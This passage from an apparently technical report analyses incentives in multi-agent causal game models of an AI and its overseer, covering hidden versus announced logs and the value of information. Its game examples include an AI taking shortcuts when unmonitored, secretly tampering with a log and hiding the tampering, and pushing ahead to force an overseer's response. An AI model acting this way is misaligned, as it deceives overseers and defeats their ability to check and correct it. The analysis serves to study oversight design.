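In these equilibria, a report can be evidence about the state and still have no value to the overseer. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.4, the state is safe with probability 0.65 after a report of "safe" and 0.56 after a report of "risky". The report has no value here because continuing is the better choice in both cases.

### Why stricter definitions of equilibrium don't settle it

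Subgame perfection, a stricter definition of equilibrium than Nash, doesn't exclude the random-report equilibrium. Each player's best decision rule depends on the other's, so no part of the game can be solved separately, and every Nash equilibrium of this game is subgame perfect.

Trembling-hand perfection is a stronger requirement, under which an equilibrium must be robust to occasional mistakes. In a perturbed game, each player must take every available action with at least some small probability, whatever they have observed. Hammond and colleagues call a profile in a MAID trembling-hand perfect if some sequence of perturbed games has equilibria that converge to the profile as these minimum probabilities shrink to zero.

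Trembling-hand perfection can exclude equilibria that subgame perfection allows. In one example with two warehouse robots, the first robot can fill orders slowly, or quickly at the risk of breaking things. The second robot can patrol and repair breakages, but may get in the first robot's way. In one subgame perfect equilibrium, the second robot patrols only if the first moves quickly, and the first moves slowly even though either speed would earn it 2. If the second robot sometimes fails to patrol by mistake, moving quickly earns the first robot slightly more than 2, so the equilibrium is not trembling-hand perfect.

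The random-report equilibrium passes the same test. Suppose each action must have a probability of at least ε, the AI still reports by tossing a coin, and the overseer continues with probability 1 − ε after either report. The AI has no better policy, because its report doesn't affect what the overseer does. The report contains no information, so the overseer's best policy is to continue as often as the rules allow, which is with probability 1 − ε. These policies form an equilibrium of the perturbed game for every ε up to 1/2, and they converge to the random-report equilibrium as ε shrinks to zero.

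The argument relies on the overseer making mistakes equally often after both reports. Suppose instead that the overseer stops by mistake at least 2% of the time after "risky" and at least 1% of the time after "safe". If the overseer otherwise always continues, the AI does slightly better by telling the truth than by tossing a coin. Trembling-hand perfection requires only one suitable sequence of perturbed games, so this doesn't disqualify the equilibrium. Requiring an equilibrium to survive every pattern of mistakes would exclude the coin toss.

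It would not solve the problem, though. Suppose the mistakes are the same and the AI writes "safe" in 40% of safe states and 60% of risky ones. A report of "safe" then leaves the overseer indifferent about stopping, so they are willing to stop 2% of the time after "safe" as well. The overseer again behaves the same way after both reports, so the AI has no reason to change its policy. If mistakes are more common after "safe", the same construction works with the two reports swapped. So whatever the pattern of small mistakes, the perturbed game has an equilibrium in which the overseer's choice doesn't depend on the report.

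Two equilibria can also have different incentives while producing the same behaviour. In one equilibrium of the hiring game from the first section, nobody goes to university and the firm hires everyone. The firm never meets a graduate, so the equilibrium conditions don't determine what it would do with one. If it would hire graduates too, the worker gets the job either way and has no instrumental control incentive on the firm's decision. If it would reject them, the worker would lose a job worth 5 by going to university, so the incentive is present.

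Both versions are trembling-hand perfect. If hard-working and lazy workers go to university by mistake equally often, the firm does best to hire graduates. If lazy workers make this mistake more than twice as often as hard-working ones, the firm does best to reject graduates. Someone watching this market would see only non-graduates getting jobs and could not tell which version it was. The definition of an incentive relative to an equilibrium therefore has to use the other players' whole decision rules, including their reactions to things that never happen. Similarly, a complete log of what an AI reported and what its overseer did may not be enough to tell whether the AI has an incentive to influence the overseer.

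### Some equilibrium, every equilibrium or a selected one

If a game has several equilibria, the claim that an agent has an incentive in that game can mean at least three things:

- **In some equilibrium:** the agent has the incentive relative to at least one equilibrium.
- **In every equilibrium:** the agent has it relative to all of them.
- **In a selected equilibrium:** the agent has it relative to a particular equilibrium, or relative to all those that satisfy a stated rule.

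In the report game, the overseer has a response incentive on the state in some Nash equilibria but not in others, even among trembling-hand perfect equilibria. If we select the equilibria with the highest payoffs, only the truthful one and its counterpart with the reports' meanings reversed remain, and the overseer has the incentive in both. But selecting by payoff assumes that the players coordinate. If the AI and the overseer start out with meaningless reports, neither can bring about one of these equilibria alone, and neither gains by changing first.

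The three claims also have different negations. Finding one equilibrium without an incentive shows that the incentive is not present in every equilibrium, but ruling it out requires showing that it is absent from all of them. A designer usually wants to know whether a harmful incentive can be ruled out in this way.

Hammond and colleagues pose this as a problem for future work and suggest asking whether an agent has a given incentive in any "rational outcome" of a game. A rational outcome is a policy profile in which every decision rule satisfies a stated assumption about how agents choose. If each agent makes only one decision and is assumed to play a best response, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria. They also suggest ruling incentives in or out according to whether they occur "under all or some policy profiles satisfying a particular equilibrium refinement", and warn that extending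 the single-agent definitions is "by no means trivial".

The paper doesn't define multi-agent incentives, and later work doesn't seem to have done so either. Fox, one of the paper's lead authors, explains in the 2024 thesis how to ask whether an intervention would raise an agent's payoff in every Nash equilibrium. But the thesis doesn't define the incentives, and its chapter on future work no longer mentions them. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) develops the same framework further, but it is about interventions rather than incentives. A search for later papers found no definitions of these incentives for causal games, though it may well have missed some.

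Outside causal games, *Subsidy design for better social outcomes* (2024) makes a similar distinction for the value of information. It studies games in which someone reveals a fact to all the players, such as whether a component in a shared system works. The paper defines the value of that information to a player as the player's cost in an equilibrium before the fact is revealed minus their cost in an equilibrium afterwards, so the value depends on which two equilibria one compares. It calls the value non-negative only if it is non-negative for every pair, and defines the worst-case value as the minimum over all pairs. This is the "every equilibrium" standard, but the paper's definition of value differs from the one above because it lets all the players change their behaviour once they have the information.

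One can also average over equilibria. Hammond and colleagues do this in a model of the British home insurance market, in which two firms set prices and a customer decides whether to switch. Switching costs £38 for customers who are willing to shop around. Each firm charges new customers £206 and existing ones £244, so these customers are indifferent between staying and leaving. Depending on what they do, the share of all customers who switch is 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72%. Hammond and colleagues weight the four outcomes equally and get an average of 36%.

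An average over equilibria is less informative about incentives. The report game has four equilibria in which neither player randomises: the truthful one, the reversed one, and two in which the AI always sends the same report and the overseer always continues. If we weight these equally, the report is worth 0.2 to the overseer on average, which is not its value in any of them. If we also include equilibria with random reports, there are infinitely many, and the average depends on how we weight them.

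### When a player is indifferent

The insurance customers illustrate another difficulty. An agent has a response incentive or an instrumental control incentive if a condition holds for all of its optimal policies, but an equilibrium contains only one policy for each agent, and an indifferent agent has many others that are just as good. Value of information and value of control don't have this problem, because they compare maximum utilities, which are the same whichever optimal policy the agent follows.

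There are two ways to apply the definitions to an equilibrium. On the best-response reading, they apply to every policy that is optimal for the agent given what the others are doing. On the played-policy reading, they apply only to the policy the agent follows in the equilibrium. That policy is always one of the agent's best responses, so any incentive on the best-response reading is also an incentive on the played-policy reading, but the reverse isn't true.

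In the random-report equilibrium, the overseer has only one best response, so the two readings agree about the overseer. The AI gets 0.6 whatever it does, so some of its best responses ignore the state, and on the best-response reading it has no response incentive. On the played-policy reading, whether it has one depends on how it randomises. If it tosses a single coin before looking at the state, as described above, its report doesn't respond to the state.

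But suppose the AI tosses two coins and uses one if the state is safe and the other if the state is risky. Each report is still equally likely in both states, so the overseer learns nothing. But half the time the coins land differently, and then changing the state would have changed the report, so this policy responds to the state by the counterfactual definition. Hammond and colleagues turn random decision rules into deterministic functions with independent noise for each thing the agent might observe, which corresponds to the two coins. They note that other constructions would work too. The played-policy reading therefore depends on a detail that affects neither the payoffs nor the probabilities. The AI has no instrumental control incentive on either reading, because no report can change the choice of an overseer who always continues.

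The two readings differ more clearly in the third equilibrium of the hiring game, where lazy workers stay away from university and hard-working ones go half the time. For hard workers to be indifferent between going and not going, the firm must hire every graduate and four-fifths of non-graduates, which makes both options worth 4 to them. A third of the non-graduates are hard-working, so the firm is indifferent about hiring them. The firm therefore treats graduates differently, and a worker's temperament affects whether they get a job. This gives the firm a response incentive on temperament under the played-policy reading, but not under the best-response reading, because hiring everyone would earn it the same 0.5 on average. For the same reason, knowing who went to university is worth nothing to the firm, even though it uses that information when hiring.

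Ties like this are more of a problem in games than for a lone agent. When a lone agent is indifferent between two actions with different outcomes, a small change in the payoffs usually breaks the tie. In a game, each player's randomising can keep the other indifferent, so the tie can survive such a change. If the job were worth slightly more or less than 5, the firm would hire a slightly different share of non-graduates in the new equilibrium, and the hard workers would still be indifferent.

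The best-response reading is also odd, because it includes policies that would break the equilibrium if the AI adopted them. Truthful reporting is a best response to an overseer who always continues, but if the AI did report truthfully, the overseer would do better to start paying attention. Still, this reading is more useful, because it leaves the single-agent definitions unchanged and counts only behaviour that the agent's payoffs require. "Incentive" has that meaning from here on. An agent without a response incentive may therefore still respond. As long as the overseer ignores the reports, the AI neither gains nor loses by making them depend on whether it is being tested.

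## Whether the other players know of a change and adapt to it

The definition of an incentive relative to an equilibrium keeps the other players' policies fixed. This means assuming, for example, that the AI would behave exactly as before if the overseer gained access to its activity log. That assumption is right if the AI doesn't know about the access. If the overseer has announced it, the AI may well behave differently, and the log could be worth much more or much less to the overseer. Fox makes the same point about supply chains, where the effect of a disruption at one firm depends on whether the other firms know about it and how they adapt.

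All four incentive concepts involve a hypothetical change, such as letting an agent see a variable or set it. In a game, we also have to specify which players know about the change before they choose their policies. The arrows in an ordinary causal game show only what affects the variables, so Hammond and colleagues add arrows that show what affects the players' choice of policy. They call the result a mechanised graph.

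### A node for every rule and every table

A mechanised graph adds one new parent to every variable in a MAID. For a decision D, the new parent is a node Π_D, whose value is the decision rule the agent uses at D. For a chance or utility variable V, it is a node Θ_V, whose value is V's probability table or payoff function. The new nodes are called "mechanisms", and the original ones are called "object-level" variables.

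The next step is to add arrows from mechanisms to decision rules. An arrow from Θ_V to Π_D means the agent takes V's table into account when it chooses its rule for D. The tables have no parents.

In the hiring game, the worker's best rule depends on whom the firm hires, and the firm's best rule depends on who goes to university. The mechanised graph therefore has an arrow in each direction between the two decision rules. These arrows form a loop, which is allowed in the mechanised graph but not in the object-level graph. Because of the loop, the two rules have to be solved together, like simultaneous equations, and there may be several solutions.

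A *rationality relation* says which rules an agent might choose. For every setting of the mechanisms with arrows into Π_D, it gives a set of decision rules for D. The set must contain at least one rule, and it contains several if the agent is indifferent. If agent *i* always plays a best response, the relation is

π_D ∈ r_D(π₋D, θ) exactly when π_D maximises Σ E_(π̂_D, π₋D)[U] over all possible rules π̂_D,

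where the sum is over agent *i*'s utility nodes, π₋D stands for all the other decision rules and θ for all the tables. A rational outcome is then a policy profile that satisfies every player's relation at once.

When an agent makes several decisions, a rational outcome under this relation need not be a Nash equilibrium, because the relation compares rules for one decision at a time. For example, an agent that enters 0-0 on the lock that opens on 9-9 can't open it by changing only one digit, so 0-0 is a rational outcome, even though the agent would do better by changing both.

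Other relations represent other assumptions. For example, a relation can require subgame perfection, or it can allow for agents with limited computing power by accepting any rule within some ε of the best.

### When one decision rule depends on another

Many of the possible arrows between mechanisms are unnecessary. Koller and Milch asked which other decision rules an agent has to know to find its own best rule. They call the rule at D′ *strategically relevant* to the rule at D if changing it can make an optimal rule at D suboptimal, even if the agent adjusts what it does in situations that never arise. To test for this, give D′ an extra parent Π_D′. The rule at D′ is irrelevant exactly when

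Π_D′ ⊥ U^D | Pa_D ∪ {D},

where Pa_D is again what the agent observes and U^D its own utility nodes downstream of D.

Hammond and colleagues extend this idea to probability tables and to any rationality relation. A mechanism M is relevant to Π_D if changing M alone can change the set of rules that the relation allows. For best responses, M is irrelevant exactly when it passes two d-separation tests in the graph that has the mechanism nodes but no arrows between them:

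M ⊥ U^D | Pa_D ∪ {D} and M ⊥ Pa_D

The proof in Fox's thesis shows where the two conditions come from. The part of the agent's expected utility that its rule can affect is

Σ Pr(u | d, pa) · π_D(d | pa) · Pr(pa) · u,

summed over utilities *u*, actions *d* and observations *pa*. The agent controls only the factor π_D. If M passes the first test, it can't change what an action leads to, given what the agent has seen. If it passes the second, it can't change how often the agent sees each thing. The same rules are then optimal whatever M is, so the test is sound.

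For completeness, Fox constructs a model for graphs that fail only the second test. The agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its payoff. Before choosing, it observes a variable Z whose distribution depends on M. While Z is always 1, a rule that chooses 1 when Z = 1 and 0 when Z = 0 is optimal, because the agent never sees Z = 0. If M changes so that Z is sometimes 0, the rule is no longer optimal.

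The two notions of relevance can give different results. In the hiring game, workers know their own temperament, so the share of lazy workers doesn't affect what either type should do and is not relevant to the worker's rule by Koller and Milch's standard. It is relevant by the broader standard, because if nobody were lazy, any instruction for lazy workers would be optimal.

The same difference shows up in the oversight diagram. Without a log, the AI's rule and the overseer's rule are each relevant to the other by either standard. A log that shows the overseer the state adds an arrow from State to Choice. Observing S then blocks the path Π_R → R ← S → UO, so the AI's reporting rule is no longer strategically relevant to the overseer's rule. It remains relevant in the broader sense only because it determines which reports the overseer ever receives. An overseer who acts sensibly in every situation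 can therefore decide what to do without predicting how the AI reports.

### Announced and unannounced changes

The players know about a pre-policy change before they choose their policies, so their policies can adapt to it. A post-policy change happens after all the players have chosen their policies, so no policy adapts to it. *Discovering Agents* (2022) distinguishes the two by whether the agents know of the change when they select their policies. Hammond and colleagues likewise stress that the distinction is about what the players know, not the order of moves in the game.

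In a mechanised graph, a post-policy change alters an object-level variable and leaves every decision rule unchanged. A pre-policy change alters a mechanism, and its effects can spread along the arrows to the decision rules. To find the result, one solves the game before making a post-policy change but after making a pre-policy change.

The hiring game shows how far apart the results can be. Its equilibria, which earlier sections introduced one by one, fall into three families:

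| Who goes to university | Whom the firm hires | Worker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Every non-graduate, and graduates with any probability | 5 |
| Half the hard workers and no lazy ones | Every graduate and 4/5 of non-graduates | 4 |
| Everybody | Every graduate, and non-graduates with probability at most 3/5 | 3.5 |

Suppose we learn only that a worker went to university, and we want to know the worker's expected payoff. The first family is ruled out, since nobody goes. In the second, only hard workers go, and they get 5 − 1 = 4. In the third, the average is 3.5. The game doesn't determine which family we are in, so the answer is the set {3.5, 4}. If we instead learn that the worker's rule is to go whatever their temperament, only the third family remains and the answer is 3.5.

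Now suppose someone forces the worker to go to university without telling the firm. Half of all workers are lazy, so going lowers the worker's payoff by 1.5 on average. In the second and third families, the firm hires every graduate and the worker gets 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. In the first family, the firm expected no graduates and may hire them with any probability *q*, so the worker gets 5*q* − 1.5. Together, these equilibria give every value from −1.5 to 3.5, but Hammond and colleagues list only the two endpoints.

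They also consider an announced lottery that sends half the workers to university regardless of temperament. A degree then carries no information about the worker, so the firm does best to hire everyone, and the worker gets 5 − 0.75 = 4.25. The answer is unique because the worker has no choice to make and the firm has only one best response. It can't be found by examining the equilibria of the original game, because none of them has half the workers attending regardless of temperament.

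These examples differ both in what happens to the worker and in what the firm knows, so the following table separates the two. The result for the unannounced lottery is calculated here from the same payoffs.

| Change | Worker's payoff if the firm doesn't know | Worker's payoff if the firm knows |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must go | Anything from −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A lottery sends half | Anything from 1.75 to 4.25 | 4.25 |

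In the top right cell, the firm will never meet a non-graduate, so it has infinitely many best responses, all of which give the worker 3.5. An answer can therefore be a single number even when the equilibrium isn't unique, as long as every equilibrium gives the same value for the quantity being asked about.

Real-world policies are often pre-policy changes. Hammond and colleagues model a British proposal to stop insurers charging existing customers more than new ones. The insurers would know about the ban before setting prices, and in the model they respond by raising their prices to £288 and £250, which leaves customers about £29 worse off on average. But these prices don't seem to be an equilibrium. If customers who are indifferent between the two insurers stay where they are, the cheaper insurer could gain by cutting its price by £1. If those customers switch, the more expensive insurer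 could gain by making the same cut.

Solving the game again can also move the players to a different equilibrium. Suppose the AI and the overseer have settled on truthful reports in the report game, and someone announces that the state is safe with probability 0.61 instead of 0.6. Truthful reporting is still an equilibrium, but so is random reporting. Hammond and colleagues usually recompute every decision rule, so either could follow the change. They also describe a "closest possible world" principle, which keeps the rules that a change doesn't affect. I expect the players to stay close to their old equilibrium after a small change to a working system, but the definition of a pre-policy change doesn't require it.

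### Two versions of each incentive

Each incentive concept can have two versions. In the post-policy version, the other players keep their equilibrium policies. In the pre-policy version, they know of the change and the game is solved again. The two kinds of change come from the published work, and the versions below are constructed from them.

| Concept | If the others don't know | If the others know and adapt |
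|---|---|---|
| Value of information | What is a hidden log worth to the overseer? | What is an announced log worth? |
| Value of control | What would the AI gain by secretly altering the log? | What would it gain if the overseer knew? |
| Response incentive | Would the overseer's choice change if the state changed? | Would the overseer adopt a different rule on hearing that the state had changed? |
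| Instrumental control incentive | Does the AI benefit from the effect of its report on the overseer's choice? | Does it benefit from the effect of its known policy on the overseer's rule? |

The post-policy value of information is the VoI_π defined earlier. For the pre-policy value, take an equilibrium π of the original game and an equilibrium π⁺ of the game with the extra arrow X → D:

VoI_pre(X; π, π⁺) = EUᵢ(π⁺) − EUᵢ(π)

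There is one such value for each pair of equilibria, and it can be negative.

For example, suppose an AI either does a task carefully or takes a shortcut, and the overseer accepts or rejects the work without being able to tell which it did. Accepted careful work is worth 2 to each of them. An accepted shortcut is worth 3 to the AI and −1 to the overseer. Rejected work is worth 0 to both.

If there were any chance that the overseer would accept the work, the AI would take the shortcut, and the overseer would then do better to reject. So in every equilibrium the overseer rejects everything and both get 0. In the equilibrium where the AI always takes the shortcut, a hidden log of how the AI did the task has no value to the overseer, because it would reveal a shortcut every time and the overseer would reject the work anyway.

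If the overseer announces the log, they can accept careful work and reject shortcuts. The AI's best response is to be careful, and both get 2, so the announced log is worth 2. In another Nash equilibrium, the overseer would reject even careful work and the AI keeps taking shortcuts, which makes the log worth 0. Subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium, because an overseer who saw careful work would lose 2 by rejecting it.

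A hidden log is useful for finding out what the AI does when it believes nobody can check. Someone deciding whether to install a log permanently needs the pre-policy value, even if they don't plan to announce the log, because an AI can adapt without being told about it. If its developers keep training it on the overseer's decisions, and those decisions depend on the log, training will tend to favour careful work.

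The same game illustrates control. Suppose the log is in place, the AI is careful, and the overseer accepts whatever the log describes as careful. If the AI could secretly make the log always read "careful", it could take shortcuts and get 3 instead of 2. If the overseer knew about the tampering, the log would be useless, the overseer would reject everything, and the AI would get 0. The AI therefore gains 1 if the tampering is secret but loses 2 if the overseer knows about it, so it also has an incentive to hide the tampering.

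Response incentives can depend on whether the overseer knows of a change. In the random-report equilibrium of the report game, the overseer always continues. If someone secretly made the state risky, the overseer would still continue and get 0. If they announced the change, the overseer would stop and get 1. So the overseer's rule responds to news about the state, but the overseer's choice doesn't respond to the state itself.

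Similarly, the AI has no instrumental control incentive on the overseer's choice in that equilibrium, but if it could credibly announce a policy of truthful reporting, the overseer would start following the reports and each would get 1 instead of 0.6.

Because pre-policy questions can have several answers, one also needs a standard for when a change counts as an improvement. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* uses a strict standard, under which the worst equilibrium after the change must be at least as good as the best one before it. The paper applies this to the worker's chance of getting a job in the hiring game. In the original game, the chance is 1 in two of the families of equilibria and 0.85 in the other (the paper prints 0.9). If everyone is hard-working and both players know it, the firm hires the worker in every equilibrium, so the change meets the standard. Leaving the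 game unchanged would not meet it, because the worst equilibrium gives a lower chance than the best.

### When only some players know

Hammond and colleagues consider changes that either everyone or no one knows about. But the worker might have another job offer the firm doesn't know about, while the firm has a new hiring quota the worker doesn't know about. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* extends the framework to cases like this, in which each player knows about some changes and not others.

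The paper proves that any change to a causal game can be built from four basic operations: fixing an object-level variable, fixing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing one. It then proves that these operations can always be ordered so that, for each player, the game at some point in the sequence is exactly as that player sees it. This works even if the players' information conflicts, because later operations can undo earlier ones.

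The order gives a procedure for working out what happens. One solves the game as it stands, fixes the policies of the players who will learn of no further changes, makes the next set of changes, and solves again for the remaining players. For a hidden log, one solves the game without it, fixes the AI's policy, adds the log, and lets the overseer choose again. For an announced log, one adds it before solving the game.

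A change to an object-level variable can also alter which decision rules depend on which. If everyone is forced to go to university, the worker's decision rule no longer affects what the firm sees, so it is no longer relevant to the firm's rule. Hiding attendance from the firm has the same effect. The paper calls a change "incentive invariant" if it neither creates nor removes any such dependence.

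The name "incentive invariant" is a little misleading, because a change that fits it can still remove an incentive. Adding a log of the state to the oversight diagram is incentive invariant under best responses, since every mechanism that was relevant to a decision rule remains relevant. But in the report game, an overseer who acts sensibly on the log matches the state whatever the AI reports, so the AI loses the instrumental control incentive it had in the truthful equilibrium.

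The paper's treatment of commitment shows most clearly why it matters who knows. A leader chooses top or bottom and a follower chooses left or right, without either seeing the other's choice. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

The leader gets 1 more from top than from bottom whatever the follower plays, so the only equilibrium is top and left, which gives the leader 2. If the leader publicly commits to bottom, the follower switches to right and the leader gets 3. If the leader instead publicly commits to playing top two-thirds of the time, the follower is indifferent, and the leader averages about 3.67 if the follower chooses right. If the leader commits to bottom privately, the follower still plays left and the leader gets 1, although the paper prints 2.

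The leader's action can't affect the follower's here, so the leader has no instrumental control incentive on the follower's choice in the ordinary sense. The leader influences the follower only through the follower's knowledge of the leader's policy. An overseer who publishes a rule for when they will audit an AI is in a similar position.

Players may also be wrong about what the others know. In another of the paper's examples, two prisoners would each serve one year if both cooperated and two years if both defected. If only one defected, that prisoner would go free and the other would serve five years. Someone falsely tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will go free if they both cooperate. Alice now sees two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If she chooses between them at random while Bob still defects, the expected total sentence rises from 4 to 4.5 years.

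This depends on Alice assuming that Bob has heard the same promise. If she knew he hadn't, she would expect him to defect and would defect too. To represent such differences in belief, Foxabbott and colleagues use a tree in which each node contains the beliefs of an agent in the node above it. In one of their examples, an AI is mistaken both about the game and about what a human believes.

An AI that only suspects it is being logged is easier to model. In the shortcut game, suppose the log is installed with probability λ. Both players know λ, but only the overseer knows whether the log is installed. If the overseer accepts all unlogged work, the AI gets 2 from being careful and an average of 3(1 − λ) from taking the shortcut. Being careful is then optimal whenever λ is at least 1/3, and when the AI is careful the overseer gets 2, the same as with a permanent log.

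With a smaller λ, the overseer can't safely accept all unlogged work. At λ = 0.2, if the overseer rejects logged shortcuts and accepts logged careful work, the AI is careful only a third of the time in equilibrium. The overseer accepts half of the unlogged work, and its average payoff falls to about 0.13.

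## Why more information can hurt a player

In the shortcut game, announcing the log raised the overseer's payoff from 0 to 2, but such an announcement can also lower a player's payoff. A lone agent never loses by seeing more, because it can ignore what it sees. In a game, a player also has to convince the others that it will do so, and often it can't.

### The push-or-wait game

Suppose an AI and its overseer have different plans for the same task. The AI can push ahead with its own plan or wait, and the overseer can give way or intervene. Each pair of payoffs below, constructed for this report, lists the AI's payoff first.

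| | Overseer gives way | Overseer intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| AI pushes ahead | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| AI waits | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |

If the AI and the overseer each choose without seeing the other's choice, there are three equilibria. In the first, the AI pushes and the overseer gives way, which gives the overseer 1. In the second, the AI waits and the overseer intervenes, which gives the overseer 3. In the third, each tosses a fair coin to decide which action to take. The overseer then gets 1.5 on average from either action, and so does the AI.

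Adding an arrow from the AI's decision to the overseer's lets the overseer see the AI's move before choosing, and we assume the AI knows this. If the AI pushes, the overseer gets 1 by giving way and 0 by intervening, so it gives way. If the AI waits, the overseer gets 2 by giving way and 3 by intervening, so it intervenes. The AI therefore expects 3 from pushing and 1 from waiting, so it pushes. This is the only subgame perfect outcome, and it gives the overseer 1.

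If the overseer looks secretly, the AI keeps the same policy. In the first two equilibria, the overseer already knows what the AI will do, so looking changes nothing. In the third, the overseer gives way after a push and intervenes after a wait, which yields 2 on average.

| Equilibrium without observation | Overseer's payoff | Value of observing if the AI knows | Value of observing secretly |
|---|---|---|---|
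| AI pushes, overseer gives way | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AI waits, overseer intervenes | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Each tosses a coin | 1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The last two columns give the pre-policy and post-policy values of the same observation. In the coin-toss equilibrium, whether the observation helps or harms the overseer depends only on whether the AI knows about it.

Plain Nash equilibrium allows other values for observing the AI's move. If the overseer sees the move and threatens to intervene with probability at least two-thirds when the AI pushes, the AI does best to wait, and the overseer gets 3. Observing is then worth 2, 0 or 1.5, depending on which of the three original equilibria it is compared with. Subgame perfection excludes this outcome because an overseer who saw a push would be worse off carrying out the threat. But an overseer who could make the threat binding, for example with an automatic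 shutdown rule, could watch the AI openly and still get 3.

Watching only some of the time can also avoid the harm. Suppose the overseer looks with probability λ, and the AI knows λ but not whether the overseer is looking at a given time. As long as λ is below 1/3, there is still an equilibrium in which the AI waits and the overseer gets 3. There is also still one in which the AI pushes half the time and the overseer gets 1.5 + 0.5λ, so occasional checks help in that equilibrium. Once λ exceeds 1/3, the AI always pushes and the overseer gets 1.

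The AI gets 3 when everyone knows that the overseer will see its move, compared with 3, 1 or 1.5 otherwise. Here, it never loses by being watched and sometimes gains. An AI in this position has a reason to make its actions easy to see, so that the overseer must respond to a move the AI has already made.

### When economists expect information to help

Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2003) credit Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that better public information may make people worse off. Insurance is the standard illustration. Suppose two farmers know that one of their crops will fail, but not whose. Both would agree to share the surviving harvest. If a reliable forecast comes out before they sign, the farmer with the healthy crop will refuse, and they lose the chance to insure each other.

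The harm in that story comes from a missed trade. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir published a guessing game in 1990 in which private information hurts the player who has it. The version here uses payoffs chosen for this report. A card is red or black with equal probability. The first player guesses its colour aloud, and then the second player guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets 2. If they name different colours, whoever is right gets 6 and the other gets nothing. With no information, the second player does best to name the other colour, and each player gets 3 on average.

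If the first player sees the card and the second player knows this, the second player copies the first player's guess, and each gets 2. That is 1 less than each got on average when the first player couldn't see the card. If the first player peeked secretly, the second would still name the other colour, and the first would get 6 every time.

Cases in which information hurts a player are usually described by comparing equilibria of two different games, one in which everybody knows that the player is informed and one in which everybody knows that the player isn't. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argues that one should instead embed both situations in a single larger game, in which the other players don't know which situation they are in. He proves that the player with better information is then never worse off at equilibrium.

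The version of push-or-wait with occasional checks is a larger game of this kind. Whatever λ is, an overseer who looks faces the same AI policy as one who doesn't, and so does at least as well. At λ = 0.9 the AI always pushes, and the overseer gets 1 with or without looking. That is 2 less than in the equilibrium where the AI waits, and the loss comes from the AI's expectation that the overseer will look. Neyman's result explains where the harm comes from, but it doesn't make a permanent, well-known monitor safe to install, because someone deciding whether to install one is choosing between two games.

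*Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) identifies a class of games in which every player benefits from more information. The condition is that the game with the information has a unique Pareto payoff profile, meaning that one combination of payoffs is at least as good for every player as any other they could jointly achieve. Policies that achieve this combination form an equilibrium, because nobody can get more by deviating. The combination is also at least as good for every player as any equilibrium with less information, because the better-informed players could still follow their old policies.

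The report game meets this condition, since both players can get 1 and neither can get more. Push-or-wait doesn't, because moving between any two of the payoffs (3,1), (2,2) and (1,3) helps one player at the other's expense. Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only that a good equilibrium exists. In the report game, the AI and the overseer can still end up with random reports and a payoff of 0.6 each.

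More information also can't hurt the player who receives it in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. With two players, the equilibrium payoff equals the most that a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does, and the extra policies that information makes available can't lower that guarantee. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games Involving Teams Against Teams*, extend this result to teams. They stress that the argument about ignoring information doesn't carry over directly, because the opponent's equilibrium behaviour can change.

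Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel also give an example outside this class in which information about nature alone hurts everyone. Two sides try to match a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each incurs an extra cost of 2 if the other side matches it exactly. When nobody knows the number, both choose 1/2 and have an expected cost of 1/6. When everybody knows it, both match it exactly and each incurs a cost of 2.

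### Defining the value in a multi-agent diagram

Wang's (2007) master's thesis, *Graphical Modeling of Asymmetric Games and Value of Information in Multi-Agent Decision*, brought this question to MAIDs. Wang defines the value of a variable N to an agent as the agent's expected utility at equilibrium when N is observed, minus its expected utility at equilibrium when nobody observes N. Separate versions cover the cases where only that agent observes N, where some subset of the agents does, and where all of them do. In every version, all the agents know who will observe N, so these are pre-policy values.

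The thesis illustrates them with an example from Bassan and colleagues. Two manufacturers, A and B, each choose to produce a large or a small quantity. Competition next year will be mild or intense, with equal probability. A's payoff comes first:

| Quantities | Mild competition | Intense competition |
|---|---|---|
| Both large | 0, 0 | −20, −20 |
| A large, B small | 6, −3 | −7, −16 |
| A small, B large | −3, 6 | −16, −7 |
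| Both small | 5, 5 | −5, −5 |

If neither firm knows the state of the market, both produce small quantities and earn an average payoff of 0. If both know it, they produce large quantities when competition is mild and small ones when it is intense, and each averages −2.5. They do worse because knowing that competition is mild reveals a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm gains by producing more but both lose when both do.

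If only A knows the state, A does even worse. A will produce a large quantity in the mild state and a small one in the intense state. B anticipates this, and its best response is to produce a large quantity. A then averages −8 and B averages −3.5, so the information is worth −8 to A. If B didn't know that A was informed, B would still produce a small quantity, and A would average 0.5.

The value also depends on what the other player already knows. If B is informed and A isn't, A gets −3.5, so learning the state too would be worth 1 to A. Wang's second version keeps the same graph but changes the payoffs. In that version, the information is worth 2 to each manufacturer if both learn it and −1.5 to a manufacturer who learns it alone. The graph therefore doesn't determine whether information helps or hurts.

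Wang distinguishes between "nature information", which concerns a chance node, and "moving information", which concerns another agent's decision. Push-or-wait is a counterexample to the thesis's theorem that moving information never has negative value to the agent who receives it, because seeing the AI's move can be worth −2 or −0.5 to the overseer. The proof lets the observer change its decision rule but assumes that the observed agent keeps its own. The theorem is therefore true when the observation is secret, but not in the situation Wang defines, where the observed agent knows about it. The definitions also treat each game as having a single equilibrium, which works for the manufacturers' game but hides that the same observation has three different values in push-or-wait.

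### The value of slightly more information

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) deals with multiple equilibria by considering only very small changes. If the noise in what a player observes changes slightly, each equilibrium usually moves slightly too, tracing out a branch. An analyst can observe which equilibrium the players are in and ask what happens as they move along its branch.

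Let θ be a list of numbers that describe the observation, such as its error rates. Let V(θ) be the player's expected utility on the chosen branch, and let f(θ) measure the amount of information in the observation. The *differential value* of the information, for a small change δθ, is

(Σ ∂V/∂θᵢ · δθᵢ) / (Σ ∂f/∂θᵢ · δθᵢ).

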